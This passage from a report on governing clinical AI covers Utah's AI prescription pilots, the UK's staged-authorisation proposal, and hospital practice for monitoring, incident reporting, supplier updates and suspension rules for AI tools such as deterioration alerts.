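Review can also make results worse. If an AI is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, and a clinician catches six of those errors but wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs, she removes six errors and adds about 20. Her review reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 0.6% of correct outputs. The Utah figures show signs of this problem, since in most cases the second physician thought the first one's request for more information was unnecessary. In several of the experiments on diagnosis, the model alone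 also did better than doctors who used it.

But errors differ in severity. If the six errors she catches would each have put someone in hospital, and the 20 she adds each lead only to a phone call, the review is still worth having. A fault in a shared model can also harm far more people than one doctor's bad habit, because it can reach every patient in the state in the same week.

AI that acts without a clinician's review also raises the question of who is accountable for the result. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as answers. Under the Utah agreement, a clinician can be the named prescriber on renewals that the AI issued, and the state won't discipline her for that alone if she had no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep the right to sue, and Doctronic says it has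 malpractice insurance for its AI. The health law scholar Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts haven't settled who is liable, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

Mello considers most of the listed drugs low-risk and worries more about scope creep. Utah has moved quickly, and in October it approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). By then the state had four such pilots, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). A first prescription, unlike a renewal, doesn't rest on a clinician's earlier decision, so we can't infer much about Nolla's safety from the evidence on Doctronic's renewals.

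### Learner plates in the United Kingdom

The UK's National Commission proposed a national version of the staged approach in September 2026. New AI models would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation once they had proved safe in real use, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Monitoring would continue throughout the product's use. The MHRA still has to build the scheme, and an important detail will be how many supervised cases a model needs.

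According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, supervised use could take place at healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. Contracts would set out which risk controls belong to the supplier and which to the hospital, so that frontline staff don't carry all the responsibility after launch. HSSIB, the safety investigator for England's health service, welcomed this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), particularly the clear lines of accountability.

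The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people. Their support for AI was conditional, and trust depends on safety, effectiveness and meaningful human oversight, according to a UK government report on the evidence. People were more comfortable with administrative uses than with diagnosis or treatment. In workshops with 78 members of the public, participants' top priority was accuracy, and they saw human oversight as a critical condition.

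Those two wishes conflict if oversight means a doctor checking every case and the doctor's review makes the system less accurate. The public could have both if oversight also includes strict limits, checks on a sample of cases and a person the patient can ask for, but it is uncertain whether the public would accept that as "meaningful". The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare expects the question to become more pressing. Its *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes* record the commissioners' agreement that regulation should prepare now for AI as capable as health professionals in many domains.

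A hospital that wants to stop reviewing every case can already write the stages into its own protocol, where the law and the product's certification allow it. The illustrative figures below are for a renewal system.

| Stage | What the system may do | Clinician's review | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose a renewal | Every case, before the prescription goes out | 600 approvals without a serious error (true rate probably below 0.5%) |
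| 2 | Issue the renewal | Every case, within one working day | 3,000 approvals in total without a serious error (probably below 0.1%) |
| 3 | Issue the renewal | Every high-risk drug, and 10% of the rest | None; this stage continues |

The 3,000 reviews take 100 hours at two minutes each. In stage 3, a service with 1,000 renewals a month, 50 of them for high-risk drugs, would review 145. This would take about five hours a month, compared with 33 hours to review every renewal.

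The condition for leaving stage 2 is hard to meet. A system that makes one serious error per 2,000 approvals has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without one. The first serious error should therefore lead to an investigation and a longer stage 2, not automatic rejection. With one error, the hospital would need about 4,750 approvals in total to reach the same 0.1%. A new model version or a longer drug list returns the system to stage 1.

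## Monitoring, incidents, updates and switching off

After a hospital relaxes its checks on an AI system, the system's test results go out of date as patients change, the laboratory buys a new analyser, staff get used to the software and the supplier replaces the model. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of the provider's instructions, but doesn't specify which figures to watch or what values should prompt action. The provider must have its own monitoring plan, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for it. A hospital that wants to see the plan should ask for it in the contract.

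### What to measure

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, suggests about a dozen indicators, but six are enough for most clinical systems. The table applies these six, with illustrative limits, to the 500-patient hospital's deterioration alert, which normally fires 30 times a day.

| Measure | Who checks, and how often | Value that requires action |
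|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against later outcomes | Clinical owner, monthly | Under 10% of alerts correct in a month, or under half of deteriorating patients flagged in a quarter |
| Results by patient group | Clinical safety officer, quarterly | Sensitivity 15 points lower in one group than overall |
| Input data | Software, daily; the IT lead reads the exceptions | Breathing rate missing from 10% of observations, or a sudden shift in an average laboratory value |
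| Alerts per 100 patients | Software, continuously | Five times the usual rate for 30 minutes: suspend. Twice the usual rate for a day: the owner investigates |
| Override rate | AI lead, monthly | A rise or fall of more than half |
| Time spent on review | AI lead, monthly | Median under 5 minutes per alert, against the 15 planned |

Accuracy matters most but takes the longest to measure. It is also hard to judge once staff respond to the alerts, so the owner should read about 50 sets of notes and check whether each patient needed treatment, instead of counting only those who got worse.

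Measuring the system's performance by patient group takes more data than most hospitals collect in a quarter. If 40 patients in a group deteriorate and the system flags 60% of them, the true rate could be about 15 percentage points higher or lower. For smaller groups, hospitals need a year's data.

Changes in input data can give an earlier warning than patient outcomes, because the hospital can see them first. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, a 2025 study, built a monitoring pipeline to detect such changes. A shift in the data doesn't prove the system has got worse, but it shows the owner where to look.

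Too many limits produce false alarms. A hospital with 40 systems and six monthly measures for each makes 240 checks a month. If ordinary variation breaches one limit in 20, staff investigate 12 false alarms a month. Setting the limits three standard deviations from the usual value would cut this to about one a month or fewer, but staff would take longer to notice small declines. Performance varies even in a stable system. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC stayed around 0.70 for 19 weeks while moving between 0.66 and 0.74. A hospital that suspended the model after its worst few weeks would probably have been reacting to ordinary variation.

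Someone outside the project should also check the figures. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) borrows a model from banking, in which front-line staff use the tools, a risk team monitors them and internal auditors verify the results. Each quarter, a hospital auditor could choose one system and recalculate one of its figures from the raw logs.

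### When clinicians override less often

The override rate is cheap to collect and easy to misread. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a month, and the override rate falls from 12% in January to 3% in June. Two quite different histories fit those figures:

| | January | June, if the software improved | June, if staff became less attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 125 | 25 | 125 |
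| Wrong outputs rejected | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Right outputs rejected | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 25 | 5 | 105 |

Some clues to why the rate fell take no extra work to gather. If it fell in the week of a new version, the software may have improved. If it fell gradually over months with no update, and the median review time dropped from 40 seconds to eight, reduced attention is the more likely cause. Neither clue is conclusive, since a better version can also lead staff to review less carefully.

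To check whether the software has improved or staff have become less attentive, another clinician can review a sample of accepted outputs without seeing either earlier answer. Of the 970 outputs that clinicians accepted in June, 0.5% were wrong if the software had improved, and 10.8% if staff had become less attentive. A sample of 50 would contain no errors or perhaps one in the first case, and about five in the second. The chance of finding none in the second case is well under 1%.

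Detecting smaller changes requires far larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6% in the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, the hospital needs about 750 cases from each period. At three minutes a case, reviewing them takes a clinician about 37 hours per period. A small department can collect the cases over a year, or review 50 a month and accept that it will detect only a large rise.

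The second clinician makes mistakes too. If she is wrong on 4% of cases, a sample of 50 will produce about two false disagreements, so a third clinician has to decide who was right. Including some outputs that the first clinician rejected also helps, because the second clinician then can't assume the AI's answer was accepted.

Laboratories have done something similar for decades. American rules require them to re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears that staff have read as negative. The second examiner generally knows the first result, so the review isn't blind, but it shows that routinely rechecking apparently normal cases is feasible.

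Planted errors test attention more directly, because the hospital knows the right answer. If clinicians reject as many planted errors as before while the override rate falls, the software has probably improved. A department needs about 80 planted errors in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share that clinicians accept. Sixteen radiologists reviewing five each would be enough.

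British breast screening already has a comparable scheme, PERFORMS, in which readers regularly assess sets of difficult mammograms with known results. It tests the readers' own skill, though, not their response to wrong AI advice. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags during live screening, then tell the screener straight away that the image was a test. A hospital would find this harder to do safely, because a false result can set off a real scan or prescription. If it wants to test staff during live work, it should use a fictitious patient, block all orders for that patient and reveal the test before anyone can act on it. Most hospitals will do better to test staff on a separate training system.

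### How many hospitals monitor their AI

The best figures come from a 2024 survey of American hospitals, reported by ONC, the federal health IT office. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after launch, and 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% answered "don't know", although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about IT at the hospital. More than one group was accountable for evaluating AI at 74% of hospitals, and a quarter named four. Sharing responsibility may make evaluation more thorough, but it may also lead each group to assume another is doing the work.

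Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* and found that 53.3% monitored most or all of their models. Their figure is probably lower because they included hospitals whose models aren't built into the patient record. About a third of the hospitals using models didn't check most of them for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after launch. Good monitoring didn't come before wider adoption, since hospitals that monitored most of their predictive models were about as likely to be using generative AI already (40.4%) as those that didn't (39.4%).

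These figures probably overstate how much hospitals monitor their AI systems. Only about half of those surveyed replied, they described their own practice, and looking at a dashboard once a year could count as monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that most of the hospitals that monitored had no continuous way to detect drift. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 article for clinicians, makes the stronger claim that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. The claims are compatible if most hospitals check their systems occasionally but few repeat the original test.

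Testing before launch seems to be more common, at least among large organisations. The Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, an American health system, and the firm KLAS Research surveyed 25 health system executives, too few to represent the country. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 92% said their organisations evaluated outside suppliers' AI before using it.

The time that audits take helps to explain the gap. Nigam Shah of Stanford told KFF Health News in January 2025 that auditing two models for fairness and reliability had taken 115 hours over eight to ten months. The same report described a University of Pennsylvania model that prompts doctors to talk to cancer patients about their end-of-life wishes. During the pandemic, the model became 7 percentage points worse at identifying the patients who would die, and the lead researcher said it had failed hundreds of times to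 prompt such conversations.

For a single imaging system, reviewing 50 cases a month at three minutes each takes 30 hours a year. If 12 radiologists each spend an hour on planted errors twice a year, that adds 24 hours. With the 48 hours that the hospital already spends on monthly reviews of a tier A system, the total is 102. Six such systems would need over 600 hours a year, so a hospital that can't find the time should buy fewer.

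### The incident procedure

If a patient on a surgical ward collapses with sepsis and the deterioration alert did not fire, the ward should respond in a fixed order.

1. **Make the patient safe.** The ward team treats her as it would any other patient. If the same fault could affect others, the site manager suspends the alert.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Within an hour, the on-call IT engineer saves the input data, the scores, the threshold, the software version and a record of what staff could see. The hospital asks the supplier to stop automatic updates, because an overnight update could replace the faulty version.
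3. **Decide whether the AI contributed.** The next day, the safety officer and a clinician who wasn't involved run the saved data through the same version. They ask whether a correct output would have changed the patient's care, and record "yes", "no" or "can't tell".
4. **Tell the provider and the authority.** The safety officer reports on reasonable suspicion, treating "can't tell" as a yes.
5. **Share the lesson.** The owner tells the patient or her family what happened, briefs the wards within a week and updates the hazard log.

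In this example, the rerun might show a score of 12, below the threshold of 14, because nobody had recorded a breathing rate. With the rate included, the score would have been 17. The software worked as designed, but the missing data contributed to the harm. Investigators who checked only for a software malfunction would have missed this.

According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance gives hospitals 24 hours to meet their duty to tell the provider "immediately" about a serious incident. The draft also warns that, until the authorities know about the incident, the system should not be altered in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A hospital can follow this rule and protect other patients by suspending the system and keeping a copy of the faulty version.

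### Where to report

Medical device law and the AI Act require reports of different events. The AI Act requires them only for serious incidents, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance. Device law's definition of an incident includes a deterioration in a device's performance, and an incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in someone's health. A near miss can therefore be reportable under device law, whereas the AI Act's definition requires that harm or a breach of rights has occurred.

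For medical devices, the European Commission's *Article 73* limits serious incident reports under the AI Act to breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. A manufacturer would report a missed sepsis case through the medical device reporting system. If an emergency triage device ranked patients lower because of their ethnicity and one of them died, the manufacturer might have to report under both the AI Act and medical device law.

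| Route | What it covers | Hospital's part | Manufacturer's usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU device law | Death or serious decline in health that a device caused or might have caused | National law decides; Germany requires reports | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| AI Act, serious incidents with medical devices | Breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | Tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authority | 15 days |
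| AI Act, a risk without an incident | Reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions | Suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay | – |
| United Kingdom, Yellow Card | Suspected problems with a medical device | Mostly voluntary for staff | 15 days for serious incidents |
| United States, device reporting | Death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to | Report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days | 30 days |

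The limit in Article 73 leaves some doubt about the hospital's own duty, because Article 26, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to report serious incidents and makes no exception for medical devices. Until the Commission clarifies this, a hospital is safest telling the provider about every serious incident within 24 hours and asking the device authority whether it wants a separate report under the AI Act. The AI Act duties for devices don't start until August 2028, but device law already applies.

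### Why staff report so few AI incidents

Boris Babic and colleagues found fewer than 1,000 adverse event reports in the FDA's database for more than 800 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, and a few products accounted for nearly all of the reports. Most of the devices had none. It is hard to believe that nearly all of these devices caused no harm.

AI errors are easy to mistake for human ones. If software misses a bleed and the radiologist misses it too, the hospital will probably record a missed diagnosis. Staff may not think of the software, since it displayed nothing. The person best placed to report the error is often the clinician who accepted it, who may expect to be blamed. Errors by an AI scribe that falls outside device regulation also have no obvious place in a system for reporting device faults.

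Respondents to a British call for evidence had similar complaints. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* reports concerns about under-reporting, inconsistent practice and low awareness of the Yellow Card scheme. One public body wanted continuous monitoring that included missed findings and near misses.

A hospital can collect many of these without asking staff to fill in another form. In the radiology department with 18 disagreements a month, the override log records 216 possible AI errors a year. The AI lead can review them, remove those where the radiologist was wrong and send the rest to the supplier each quarter. For other incidents, every report form should include a question about whether software was involved, and which version. The safety officer should check the logs even if the answer is "not sure".

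### When the supplier changes the software

An update can invalidate a local test even if the new version is better on average. Suppose a department runs the old and new versions of its bleed detector on the same 200 archived scans with bleeding. The old version finds 180 of the bleeds. The new one finds 184, including 12 that the old one missed, but it misses eight that the old one found. If all eight are small bleeds at the back of the head, radiologists who have learned to trust the software there are at greater risk of missing them. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the people using it perform worse, because what they had learned about when to trust it no longer holds.

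Changes to other equipment can also alter an AI's results. In 2023 Clarisse de Vries and colleagues tested a breast screening AI on three years of mammograms from one British region. After a software upgrade to the mammography machines, the share of women the AI would have recalled roughly tripled, although the AI hadn't changed. The hospital's rule on updates should therefore cover scanners, laboratory analysers and the patient record system as well as the AI.

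Regulators control some updates but leave local retesting to the hospital. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and how it will manage their risks. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA will have reviewed the plan, but it may not have reviewed the updated model that the hospital receives.

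The AI Act achieves a similar result by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

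When a system's performance declines, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends reviewing, recalibrating, retraining, restricting or withdrawing it, depending on the risk. A hospital can review, restrict or withdraw a system by itself. But Dennstädt and colleagues warn that retraining a model on local data could be a substantial modification and require full recertification, and a hospital that retrained the model itself could become the provider. Moving a threshold within the range that the instructions allow carries much less legal risk.

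In Dennstädt and colleagues' hypothetical cancer centre, staff don't install a new version until the technical lead has read the supplier's validation report, and they test updates on past local cases. A contract can make this possible by requiring the supplier to:

- give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, with a list of changes and the test results
- let the hospital run both versions on its own test set before the new one goes live
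- keep the old version available for 60 days and restore it within 24 hours on request.

The hospital should not share its test cases with the supplier, since a model trained on them would score well because it had already seen them. The hospital should also add recent cases each year.

Urgent security fixes can't wait 30 days, so the hospital could run a quick test on 50 cases, install the fix and double the number of blind reviews for the next two weeks. If the supplier runs the software on its own servers and refuses to keep old versions, the hospital can't return to an earlier version and can only switch the system off and use the manual process.

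### The suspension rule

In April 2020, the AI governing committee at the University of Michigan's hospital decided to switch off the first version of Epic's sepsis model. COVID-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients and weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was raising false alerts. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described the case in 2021.

Andrew Wong and colleagues later counted the same model's alerts at 24 American hospitals. As the pandemic began, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. But the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so the total number of alerts rose by only 43%. Staff monitoring only the total would have missed much of the change, so the hospital should count alerts per 100 patients.

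Even on that measure, the rise was far below the fivefold limit for immediate suspension. That limit suits a sudden technical fault, but a slower rise can also overwhelm staff. At 15 minutes an alert, the one response nurse on duty can handle at most 96 alerts in 24 hours, or 3.2 times the usual number. The rule therefore needs a lower limit for problems that last. A full version for the deterioration alert might read:

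> The site manager, the clinical owner and the clinical safety officer may each suspend the alert without asking anyone. They do so at once if scores stop for 30 minutes, if alerts per 100 patients reach five times the usual rate for 30 minutes, if a score appears in the wrong patient's record, or if a patient comes to serious harm and the alert may have contributed. The owner also suspends it if the alert rate stays at twice the usual level for 24 hours without explanation, or if accuracy falls below its limit. Any nurse or doctor may ask the site manager to suspend it, and the site manager decides within 15 minutes. While the alert is off, every ward screen shows "Deterioration alert off: use the manual score". The site manager phones the nurse in charge of each ward within 20 minutes and records the time, and nurses repeat the message at each handover. Nurses calculate the manual warning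 score at least every four hours, and the response nurse sees the patients with the highest scores first. If the fault could put patients at risk even when staff follow the instructions, the safety officer tells the provider and the authority within 24 hours. The alert restarts only when the supplier has explained the cause in writing, the repaired version has given correct results on 50 stored cases, including those that failed, and the system has run silently for 48 hours at a normal alert rate. The owner approves the restart after a minor fault, and the AI committee approves it after harm to a patient.

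Nurses have to be using the manual process before the hospital needs to fall back on it. If they have stopped calculating the warning score because the software does it for them, restarting at one minute per patient every four hours adds 50 hours of nursing work a day across 500 patients. Staff who have never calculated the score by hand will also make mistakes. It is safer to keep manual scoring as part of ordinary observation rounds.

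Switching the system off protects only future patients. The owner also has to find out when the fault began and check the patients the system has handled since then. If a bleed detector that processes 20 head scans a day has been faulty for nine days, a radiologist needs to reread about 180 scans, which takes nine hours at three minutes each. The radiologist starts with the scans the software marked as normal, because those patients may already have gone home.
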